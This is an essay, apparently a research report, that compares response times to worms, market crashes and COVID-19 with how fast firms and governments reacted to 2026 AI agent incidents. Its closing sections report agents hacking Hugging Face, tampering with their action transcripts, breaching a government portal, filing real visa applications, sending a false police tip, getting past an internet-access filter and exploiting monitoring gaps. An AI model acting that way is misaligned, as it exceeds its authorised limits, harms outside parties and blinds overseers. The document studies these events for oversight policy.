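In a simulation of a worm like Code Red, blacklisting each machine within 20 minutes of its infection, about the time it takes to find another machine to infect, kept infections below 1% for 24 hours. Content filtering could start as late as two hours after the outbreak began, because one description of the worm is enough to block every copy.

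Faster worms leave much less time. If a worm sends 100 probes a second, networks have to start content filtering within 18 minutes, or blacklisting within three minutes, to keep infections to 10%. At 1,000 probes a second, even content filtering has to start within about two minutes. Slammer would leave even less time, since the growth equation implies that it would spread from a single infected machine to 1% of its 75,000 victims in about 80 seconds.

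These limits apply when every network takes part and receives the alert at the same moment. In a simulation of Code Red with a two-hour reaction time, the worm still infected more than a quarter of vulnerable computers when three quarters of customer networks filtered traffic at their edges. When the 40 largest internet providers did the filtering instead, infections stayed below 5%, because most traffic passes through those providers.

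Even the 100 largest internet providers could not keep a worm that sent 100 probes a second from infecting at least 18% of vulnerable computers, however quickly they reacted. They covered about 99% of the paths between those computers, but the worm kept spreading through the rest. So an instant response by almost everyone can still fail if the danger can spread through the few who do not take part.

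### WannaCry

WannaCry struck on 12 May 2017, encrypting people's files and demanding money to unlock them. It spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched 59 days earlier. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of hospital trusts in England.

The British security researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed that WannaCry tried to contact an unregistered web address. He registered the address to track infections and found that this stopped the spread, because the program was written to shut down if the address answered. He did this within hours of the outbreak, before most American offices had been open long.

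This is weak evidence that people can stop a fast outbreak once it has started. Hutchins did not know what registering the address would do, and a version without that check would have kept spreading. Registering the address also did not unlock files that WannaCry had already encrypted.

### The Flash Crash, minute by minute

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and recovered within about half an hour. The worst of the fall began in the *E-Mini*, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. The times below are in New York time and come from *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the US regulators of futures and shares.

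| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company's program starts to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, which had bought some of the contracts, start selling too, and the price falls by about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | These traders exchange over 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, and the price falls by another 1.7% |
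| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, the price steadies and then starts to recover |
| 2:45 to 3:00 | Many individual shares and funds keep falling, and some trade for a cent |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at reasonable prices |

The fund company had set its program to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. When high-frequency traders passed the same contracts back and forth, volume rose, so the program sold faster. An earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours, but this one took about 20 minutes. Meanwhile, buyers withdrew, and offers to buy the E-Mini fell from nearly $6 billion that morning to $58 million.

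CME, the company that runs the exchange, disputed the emphasis on the fund's sale, saying the sale was a legitimate hedge, made up only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume, and came after the market had already deteriorated. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues concluded in *The Flash Crash* that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. Whatever the cause, people had little time to intervene once the price was falling fastest.

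The pause was too short for anyone to investigate, but it interrupted the cycle of selling and gave buyers time to return. One event isn't enough to rule out that the price would have recovered anyway, but the timing is good evidence that the pause helped, because the price had been falling until the pause and began to rise soon after it. According to initial figures from the SEC (2010), the E-Mini was 9.2% below the previous day's close at its lowest point and 5.1% below it at 3 p.m.

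The pause did not cover individual shares, and the worst prices there came after it. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier. The exchanges cancelled these trades that evening, but people who had sold at a 50% loss fell short of the 60% cutoff and had to accept it.

### Knight Capital

The trading company Knight Capital had a longer warning. The SEC reconstructed the company's failure in a 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

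Knight stopped using a feature called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, it moved the code that Power Peg relied on to detect when an order was complete, and did not retest the feature. In 2012, Knight wrote new code that reused the signal that had once switched Power Peg on.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 27 July 2012 | A technician installs the new code on seven of eight servers and misses the last |
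| 1 August, 8:01 a.m. | Knight's system starts sending staff e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled" |
| 9:30 | The market opens after 97 of these e-mails, and the eighth server starts sending orders without stopping |
| Around the opening | Senior staff see a large position growing but cannot quickly find its source |
| During the next 45 minutes | Staff remove the new code from the seven working servers, which makes those servers fail too |
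| About 10:15 | Knight stops the orders |

Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into over four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold $3.15 billion of shares by mistake. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

The account that held these positions had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. At the average rate of trading, Knight would have passed the limit in less than a second. The screen that staff used to monitor positions did not show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy.

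The e-mails gave Knight 89 minutes' notice, but its engineers had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the failure by treating the messages as alerts or by having a second technician check the installation.

Knight also had an earlier warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk used test data by mistake. It corrected that fault without asking whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

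### Automatic limits and how well they work

A *circuit breaker* stops trading automatically when prices move too far. Within weeks of the Flash Crash, the SEC and exchanges were working on limits for individual stocks. The first version paused trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. In 2013 exchanges began replacing this with *limit up-limit down*, which blocks trades outside a band around the recent average price. For most large companies the band is 5% either way during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. A 7% fall in the S&P 500 pauses the whole stock market for 15 minutes.

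Price limits would have been a poor defence against Knight's error, because the SEC identified moves of more than 10% in only 37 of the 154 stocks. A limit on Knight's own orders would have worked much better, and the SEC had required brokers to have such limits since 2011. Knight had concluded that it complied with this rule, but it later paid $12 million in the first case the SEC brought under it (SEC, 2013).

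On 24 August 2015, American shares opened sharply lower after heavy falls in China, and the new price bands triggered 1,278 trading pauses in 471 stocks and exchange-traded funds. The bands prevented trades at a cent, but the pauses disrupted the trading that normally keeps a fund's price close to the value of the shares it holds. Traders could not do this properly while the fund or many of its shares were paused, and some funds fell much further than their holdings. A pause that protects one market can therefore disrupt another that depends on it.

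In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed the stock market for the day after a 7% fall. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators then suspended the rule. One common explanation is that traders rushed to sell before the limit stopped them. In March 2020 the American market-wide circuit breaker paused trading on four days, and trading resumed each time. Prices still kept falling for much of the month because the pandemic was a real threat to the economy.

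These cases suggest that automatic pauses can interrupt a fault or a temporary shortage of buyers, but are less useful when the cause remains after the pause. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well in 2010 but might be too short after major news.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

If an AI system could do serious harm within seconds or minutes, its developer would have to decide in advance what should stop it, such as an automatic limit on how many computers an agent may contact or how much it may spend in an hour. Such a limit would work before anyone knew why the agent was misbehaving. *Internet Quarantine* describes a similar limit proposed for worms, which restricts how fast each computer can contact new ones. If every computer had it, a worm could spread up to ten times more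 slowly, though still exponentially.

However, the programs in these cases did not adapt to people's defences. SpaceDaily reports that Code Red's second phase, an attack on the White House website, failed because the site's administrator had changed its numeric address. A capable AI agent could have looked up the new one. An agent could also rewrite its code for each victim, so that no single filter recognised every copy. Moore and colleagues point out that content filtering would then work no better than blacklisting. For their simulated Code Red, this would cut the time defenders have to respond from two hours to 20 minutes.

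An agent that knew about an automatic limit might stay just below it, but the limit would still slow it down.

A large AI model would also be much slower to copy than Slammer. If its files took up a terabyte, sending them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take more than two hours, and the receiving computers would need suitable chips. An agent could avoid this delay by attacking other computers without copying itself to them, as in the break-ins with ARTEX.

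Most of the damage in these cases was also reversible. Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, and restarting a computer removed Slammer, though an unpatched machine could be reinfected. Knight did not get its money back, but other companies took over its trading and the market kept working. These cases are therefore weak evidence of how people would recover from harm that disabled the institutions needed to repair it.

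The comparison may also overstate how much time people would have to prepare. People had between one and six months to install the patches before these worms struck. If AI systems could turn a newly published flaw into a worm within ten days, even the 16 days that most administrators needed after Code Red would be too long.

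## What a week's delay cost in early COVID-19

In early 2020 governments had weeks to respond to COVID-19, far longer than anyone had against Slammer, and most still acted late. Their advisers were experienced, and the countermeasure, keeping people apart, was simple. But the outbreak grew exponentially at first, as the computer worms did, so a short delay could make a large difference.

### The cost of waiting

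If infections double every T days, a delay of d days multiplies them by

2^(d/T)

If infections double every three days, a week's delay means about five times as many infections when action begins, or 2.6 times as many if they double every five days. If the measures then work as well as they would have a week earlier, the total number of infections over the whole wave grows by about the same factor, as long as most people have not yet caught the virus.

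Delay also makes restrictions last longer. Suppose infections double every three days before a lockdown and halve every two weeks during it. One extra week of growth then takes nearly five weeks of lockdown to undo.

An error in the estimated doubling time changes how much time people think they have. In mid-March, the British government's scientific advisers were still working with a doubling time of about five days. By 23 March, they had a doubling time of three to four days for the number of patients in intensive care. Hospitals with room for 32 times their current number of patients would fill up in 25 days if that number doubled every five days, but in 15 days if it doubled every three.

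### Why the reported numbers looked small

By 12 March 2020 the UK had reported 590 cases and ten deaths. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that people struggled to grasp how quickly exponential growth would turn such numbers into very large ones. By 23 March reported deaths had risen to 335.

The reported numbers also lagged behind the outbreak and understated its size. Symptoms typically appeared about five days after infection, though people could pass on the virus before then. Deaths occurred about three weeks after infection on average. Many people who fell ill could not get a test. By 13 March it was clear that the UK had several times as many cases as officials had previously estimated, according to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*.

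The deaths allow a rough estimate of how many people had been infected. *The 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England* (Knock, Whittles and Lees, 2020) estimated that 1.25% of infected people died early in the epidemic. Ten deaths therefore imply about 800 infections three weeks earlier. If infections had doubled every five days, there would have been about 15,000 by 12 March. Doubling every three days would have produced about 100,000. Ten deaths are too few for a precise estimate, but both results are far above 590.

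The related virus SARS was easier to contain in 2003. Jeremy Farrar, who directed the medical charity Wellcome in 2020, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that people without symptoms rarely if ever passed SARS on, so isolating the sick was enough to end a chain of infection.

### From the first cases to the lockdowns

Nobody knows exactly when the outbreak began. A lawyer said in an opening statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the virus emerged sometime between mid-October and mid-December 2019.

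| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 December 2019 | Date of the first reported case, which doctors identified only later |
| 31 December | Authorities in the Chinese city of Wuhan report a cluster of pneumonia cases |
| 23 January 2020 | China locks down Wuhan |
| 30 January | The World Health Organization (WHO) declares an international emergency |
| 21 February | Italy discovers an outbreak in Lombardy |
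| 9 March | Italy announces a national lockdown |
| 13 March | The United States declares a national emergency |
| 16 March | The UK advises people to avoid unnecessary contact |
| 19 March | California becomes the first US state to order everyone to stay at home |
| 23 March | The UK announces a mandatory lockdown |

Some experts reacted much sooner than governments. The epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that a report from Wuhan's health authority had alarmed him from about 8 January, and he e-mailed Farrar about the outbreak on 21 January.

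Italy's lockdown came 39 days after the WHO's declaration, California's after 49 days and the UK's after 53. In *Module 2 Report*, the Inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, called February 2020 "a lost month". She found that all four UK governments had relied partly on misleading assurances that the country was well prepared. They had no plan for a mandatory lockdown, so officials had to work out how to impose one while infections were doubling.

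Italy's hospitals were filling up, which was another warning to the UK and the United States and much harder to dismiss. But the UK announced its lockdown two weeks after Italy did, enough time for infections to double nearly five times if they doubled every three days.

South Korea and Taiwan acted earlier. South Korea and the United States both confirmed their first cases around 20 January. A week later, South Korean officials asked companies to develop tests, and approved the first on 4 February. When a large outbreak began in the city of Daegu two weeks after that, health workers could test contacts widely and isolate those infected. New cases peaked at about 900 a day at the end of February and fell to about 100 by mid-March, without a national stay-at-home order.

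Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December 2019, the day of the first public report. It recorded seven COVID-19 deaths in 2020, and South Korea recorded fewer than 1,000. The UK, whose population is less than a third larger than South Korea's, recorded more than 70,000.

Timing explains only part of these differences. Taiwan and South Korea also had strict border controls, extensive contact tracing and recent experience of dangerous coronaviruses. Starting earlier also let them use different measures, since contact tracing is practical only while there are few cases.

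### Estimates of the deaths from delay

In *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020) modelled each American county as a separate population, with people travelling between counties. They used reported infections and deaths, along with data on people's movements, to estimate how transmission had changed in each county. To estimate the effect of introducing the same measures earlier, they then moved those changes to earlier dates and simulated the outbreak again.

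A preprint of May 2020 estimated that acting a week earlier would have prevented 62% of reported infections and 55% of reported deaths, or roughly 36,000 of the 65,000 deaths reported by 3 May. The Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* (2020) gives a 95% interval of 46% to 62% for deaths. Acting two weeks earlier would have prevented about 83% of the deaths.

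According to Hallett's report, published in November 2025, starting the lockdown a week earlier would have reduced deaths in England up to 1 July 2020 by 48%, or about 23,000. The percentage comes from the model by Knock and colleagues and from evidence by Neil Ferguson, one of its authors. In an earlier version of the model, locking down a week earlier reduced estimated deaths from 36,700 to 15,700 (95% interval 8,900 to 26,800).

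Applying the delay formula backwards shows the average doubling time that would produce each result.

| Estimate | Earlier action | Reduction in deaths | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pei and colleagues, preprint | One week | 55% | 6.1 days |
| Pei and colleagues, preprint | Two weeks | 83% | 5.5 days |
| Knock and colleagues, 2020 version | One week | 57% | 5.7 days |
| Hallett | One week | 48% | 7.4 days |

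These estimates are closer to a doubling of deaths for each week of delay than to the fivefold increase in the first example. People may already have slowed the spread a little before the official measures, and lockdowns may have done less to prevent some deaths, such as those in care homes.

Studies of case numbers elsewhere found larger effects. The review *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic* describes a model of China's outbreak by Yang and colleagues, in which acting five days earlier than China did would have led to 40,991 cases by the end of April, and acting five days later to 351,874. This more than eightfold difference over ten days implies a doubling time of about 3.2 days. In Dehning and colleagues' model of Germany's outbreak, a five-day shift changed the number of cases at least threefold.

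### Whether the lockdown caused the fall

Critics of these estimates object that people changed their behaviour before governments ordered them to. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports an analysis by Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson of Oxford, who argue that the English model mixes the effect of earlier legal restrictions with that of earlier voluntary changes. Many people had cut their travel and social contact before 23 March.

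In an earlier article, Heneghan used the timing of deaths to argue that infections fell before the lockdown could have had much effect. Deaths peaked on 8 April, and the average time from infection to death was about 21 days, which puts the peak of infections around 18 March. But some patients died after many weeks, which makes the average delay longer than the most common one. Deaths can therefore peak less than 21 days after infections do, so infections could have kept rising until 23 March.

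Wood and Wit (2021), in *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, make a stronger case because they account for the whole range of delays. They rebuilt the model by Knock and colleagues, which let the trend in transmission change only on dates chosen to match government announcements and measures, and instead let the data determine when the trend changed. They found that R, the average number of people each infected person infects, had probably fallen below 1 some days before the lockdown. They concluded that the model was not a sound basis for estimating deaths under a different lockdown date, but they did not claim that lockdowns had no effect.

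If they are right, the advice of 16 March and people's own caution did more to reduce infections than the legal order. But delay could still have done harm, because earlier advice might have reduced them sooner. Hallett thought that if the measures of 16 March had come sooner, the mandatory lockdown might have been shorter or even unnecessary.

The 48% figure came from a scenario that moved both the voluntary measures and the lockdown forward by a week, so the Inquiry should not have attributed the whole reduction to an earlier lockdown. Ed Humpherson, head of the Office for Statistics Regulation, made this point in a February 2026 letter, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, after checking the scenario with Ferguson. He also objected that the report's executive summary presented the figure as "established" by modelling.

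In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, accepted that this word was too definitive. He said that the finding on timing rested on all the evidence the Inquiry had heard, and that the main report used more cautious language. Heneghan and Jefferson also said that the modelling was not a peer-reviewed study in a scientific journal. However, Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021) had published the model in *Science Translational Medicine*, in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*.

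A harder problem is that the models assume people would have complied just as well a week earlier, when they had seen fewer deaths. If people stayed home partly because the news frightened them, an earlier order might have worked less well, which would make the estimates too high.

The American estimates depend on similar assumptions. Johns Hopkins' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States*, a review of the preprint, points out that Pei and colleagues treated all the measures as one package and that their results apply mainly to dense cities. Their study is therefore better evidence that reducing contact earlier would have saved lives than that issuing any particular order earlier would have.

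### Whether later waves would have cancelled the gain

When an early lockdown ends, more people can still catch the virus than after a later one. *Optimal timing of one-shot interventions for epidemic control* examines a short intervention that a government can use only once. Starting it close to the peak minimises total infections, because an earlier start allows a larger rebound. An early start is better if the goal is to delay infections for as long as possible.

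England's first wave left limited immunity. Knock and colleagues estimated that between 4.8% and 15.4% of people, depending on the region, had caught the virus by 1 December 2020. But even a small loss of immunity can matter over time, because if each infected person infects 5% more people on average, the outbreak is about 60% larger after ten rounds of infection. A smaller first wave could therefore have led to a somewhat larger second one, unless the government had responded to the faster growth.

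Delaying an infection was still valuable because treatment improved. Knock and colleagues estimate that the share of infected people who died fell from 1.25% to 0.77%, so someone who caught the virus later in the year was nearly 40% less likely to die. Vaccination began in December 2020. Taiwan's experience suggests that much of the gain can last. By the end of 2022 it had recorded about 15,000 deaths, nearly all after vaccines became available, but its deaths per person were still only about a fifth of the UK's.

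### Acting while the visible damage is small

When an outbreak doubles every few days, waiting for better evidence is costly. Suppose acting now costs £1 billion, while waiting a week costs £10 billion if the danger is real and nothing if it is not. Acting now is then cheaper on average if the chance that the danger is real is above 10%.

Some alarms will be false. Farrar describes a bird flu outbreak in Vietnam that killed about 60% of the people who caught it but never went much beyond 100 cases. A government that imposed a lockdown after every such report would do a lot of unnecessary harm. South Korea's early work on tests is a better model for responding to uncertain warnings, because little would have been lost if the outbreak had faded.

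Other hazards may lack some of the features that made a response to COVID-19 possible. Within weeks, health officials could estimate the doubling time from cases, hospital admissions and deaths, whereas people exposed to some industrial poisons fell ill only decades later. Even before scientists understood the virus, keeping people apart was likely to slow it, as with any respiratory virus. The only equally dependable remedy for a misaligned AI system is not using it, which would not help if the system had already escaped.

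A week's delay would also matter much less if the danger grew only as fast as AI capability. At a four-month doubling time, capability grows by about 4% in a week and takes more than nine months to grow fivefold. But harm from AI could spread much faster than capability grows if agents copied themselves from computer to computer. The harm could also become irreversible at a particular threshold, in which case a short delay might make no difference or might rule out recovery.

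Governments also had several chances to apply what they had learned about COVID-19. Hallett found that in autumn 2020 the UK's governments repeated many of their mistakes, even though they had better data and more tests, and scientists had predicted a second wave. England did not introduce a short lockdown in September or early October, when one might have been enough, and began its second national lockdown on 5 November.

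## How long institutions take to respond

The governments that responded late to COVID-19 lost time both recognising the danger and working out what to do about it. Dividing the response time into stages is useful because a measure that shortens one stage may not shorten another.

### The stages of a response

People first have to notice that something is wrong and find the cause. They then have to tell those with the authority to act. Those people have to agree that the danger is serious, decide what to do and carry out the decision.

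In the worked example, a response takes 24 months, 10 for technical work and 14 for agreement and adoption. The table uses invented figures to divide this time among the stages, and shows the effect of AI that does the technical work 10 times as fast.

| Stage | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 3 months | 0.3 months |
| Establishing the cause | 3 months | 0.3 months |
| Telling those with authority | 1 month | 1 month |
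| Agreeing | 6 months | 6 months |
| Deciding | 4 months | 4 months |
| Carrying out | 7 months | 3.4 months |
| Total | 24 months | 15 months |

Faster AI could save at most one more month, because the other 14 months are human work. If AI progressed twice as fast, those 14 months would take up the whole warning interval.

### Which stages AI could speed up

AI can probably help most with noticing a problem and establishing its cause, at least when the evidence is digital. A monitoring system can check every action an agent takes, while people have time to check only a few. But the evidence has to be intact, and Chan and colleagues report that the agents that hacked Hugging Face tried to tamper with the transcripts of their actions.

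Carrying out a decision is harder to speed up if it involves physical work. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could accelerate the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine and give it to each recipient. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days after the virus's genome was published in January 2020. American regulators authorised it that December, after trials that faster computing could not have replaced.

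Human schedules also slow institutions down. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought give the example of the American drug regulator, which has to announce meetings of its advisory committees at least 15 days ahead. It held its key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because of this rule. A government can waive such a rule in an emergency, but someone has to think of doing so in time.

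Rushing a decision can make it worse. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century happening ten times as fast. In their scenario, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course.

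### How long AI laws have taken

Laws are among the slowest responses, because a majority has to agree on the details and companies usually get time to prepare. The last column of the table shows how many times AI capability would double if a response began now and took as long as each AI law did, assuming a doubling every four months. AI did not improve at that rate throughout the years the table covers.

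| Law | Start | Duties or enforcement begin | Time | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, enforcement against general-purpose models | Proposed April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 months | 16 |
| EU AI Act, first high-risk uses | Proposed April 2021 | December 2027 | 79 months | 20 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk AI in regulated products | Proposed April 2021 | August 2028 | 87 months | 22 |
| California SB 53 | Introduced January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months | 3 |
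| New York RAISE Act | Introduced March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | 5.5 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Session began January 2025 | January 2027 | At most 24 months | At most 6 |

The 63-month figure somewhat overstates how slowly the EU responded, because its original proposal did not cover general-purpose models. Lawmakers added them during the negotiations. Counting from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gives 44 months, or 11 doublings, which is still more than the seven in the worked example.

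EU lawmakers needed about 32 months to reach a political agreement and another eight to bring the law into force. The remaining 24 months were a deliberate delay to give companies and regulators time to prepare, which a legislature could shorten if it thought the danger was urgent. Models released before August 2025 still get a further transition period, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

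The duties for high-risk uses, such as AI that sorts job applications, were due to start in August 2026. The EU postponed the first of them by 16 months, or four doublings, in an amendment that took effect six days before the deadline. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates. The Commission had proposed the amendment about eight months earlier, so the EU can legislate fairly quickly when enough of its members agree.

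The American states were faster, but their laws require less. The disclosure rules in California's SB 53 could help people notice a danger but would not stop it. The state's governor had vetoed a stricter bill in September 2024. Counting from that bill's introduction, California took 23 months, or nearly six doublings, to bring a law into effect.

A federal law could take longer still. Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats in the November 2026 elections, according to Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. An AI bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, so at least four Republicans would have to support it. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so at least 11 Republican senators and about 40 Republican representatives would have to vote for it.

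Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, but public agreement is not enough to get a strict law past a president who opposes one. He thinks popular measures, such as protecting AI companies' models from theft, could become law sooner, as could rules that Congress attaches to bills it has to pass anyway.

### The agent incidents of 2026

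The AI incidents of 2026 show how long the earlier stages take. The dates below for the Hugging Face hack come from OpenAI's technical report and Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, and those for the visa applications come from *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026).

| Event | Company discovers it | Disclosure | Company action | Government action |
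|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents hack Hugging Face, 9 to 13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July | Containment from 20 July, training pause announced 18 August | EU demands information, reported 14 October |
| OpenAI agent breaches Australia's Medicare statistics portal, by late August | By late August | To the government a month after discovery, public by 23 September | Apology | None possible before the notice |
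| Claude models breach three organisations, from April | After a review began on 23 July | 30 July | Some tests and training halted, announced 31 August | EU demands information, reported 14 October |
| Anthropic model files 20 visa applications, May and August | Late September | To the State Department on 8 October, public on 9 October | Report on these and other incidents | White House demands immediate reporting, 9 October |

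Noticing took longest in the two Anthropic cases. The visa application in May went undetected for more than four months, long enough for capability to double. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but when the copy failed to load, it found and submitted the real one. The State Department processed none of the applications.

Once Anthropic started looking for breaches, it went through more than 140,000 test runs and published its findings within a week. If it had made such checks routine, it could probably have found the first breach within days instead of after about three months. OpenAI was also slow to notice, since Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI realised its own agents were probably responsible.

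In the Medicare case, most of the known delay came after discovery. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI waited a month before e-mailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

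Stricter reporting deadlines would help in cases like these, but less with undiscovered incidents. Illinois and New York will require reports within 72 hours. The state laws also define reportable incidents narrowly, and Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met the definitions.

A false tip to the Philadelphia police shows delays in both detection and reporting. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), an Anthropic model submitted the tip in July, the company detected it in late September, and the police heard in early October. A 72-hour reporting deadline could have saved at most a week or two, because the rest of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip.

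### What the companies paused

Companies can act faster than governments because they control their own models. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) for two weeks. The pause covered models meant for release. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted cyber tests by outside organisations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

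OpenAI's next response was quicker and broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, testing and use of tools for its most capable models. This account comes from Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents in the summer, when agents had probed US government websites. If that is right, the response took much longer than five days.

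These pauses were too short to change the warning interval much. Two weeks is about a ninth of a four-month doubling time, and a pause at one company does not slow the others. OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but according to thezvi it had released Astra 6.2 by late November, so the public waited only a month or two longer for a new version. The pauses may still have been worthwhile if OpenAI used them to fix its safeguards, because it would otherwise have been running dangerous agents during the repairs.

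### What governments have done

On 29 September, 82 days after the Hugging Face attack began, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. The accord is a single page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, and hire outside auditors, with an independent committee of each company's board reviewing the results. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The companies could agree this quickly partly because they committed to little that anyone could enforce.

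On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It responded to Anthropic's visa applications on the day the company contacted it, and told all AI companies to report incidents immediately. In its statement, the force called this "not optional" but, as Curi and colleagues point out, did not explain how the government would enforce it or what the penalties would be. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the force's charter proposes to examine whether the law should require such reports. The force's own report is due after 120 days, by which time capability would have doubled once.

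In mid-October three federal agencies published guidance on incidents in the training and testing of advanced agents. Hoefer explains that it covers any significant uninstructed action that compromises the limits an operator has set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. It also covers near misses. The agencies ask companies to keep tamper-resistant logs and to find the root cause of an incident before restarting a system. The guidance is much broader than the state laws and would give people more early evidence, but it is voluntary.

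Candid reports also create legal risks. Hoefer points out that a report of what failed and when engineers knew is as useful to someone suing the company as to someone trying to prevent the next failure. A government that wants early reports may therefore have to promise some protection to companies that make them, which would reduce its power to punish negligence.

Existing law has not yet filled the gap. The main US law against hacking requires proof that someone intended to access a computer without permission, and Fischer and Presta argue that this requirement is hard to apply when an AI system acted by itself. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. The Justice Department set up a task force on 13 October and announced it on 5 November, but Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026)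 says its effect is not yet known.

The EU already had an AI law and used its new enforcement powers within a month. Its AI Office could enforce the rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. By 14 October it had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). That was 97 days after the Hugging Face attack began, or about 80% of a four-month doubling time.

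Whether the law applies is still in dispute. Some lawyers argue that it does not cover models still in testing. An EU official replied that it applies once a model leaves the test environment and affects the European market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the Hugging Face hack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. If a company challenged the EU's interpretation in court, the response could take months or years longer.

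### What embedded evaluators have done

Outside experts who work inside a company could notice problems before regulators do. METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. They found several weaknesses in the monitoring of OpenAI's agents, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified this. The public got only a broad summary, on 22 October, more than two months after the visit ended.

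On 12 September Anthropic pledged to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. OpenAI signed its first agreements with embedded evaluators 65 days later, choosing METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi calls these good choices but argues that the agreements fall well short of the pledge. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

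Apollo is sending six people for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. Capability could double before they finish, so their conclusions may describe models that OpenAI has already replaced. Continuous access would reduce this problem. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but it may not ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

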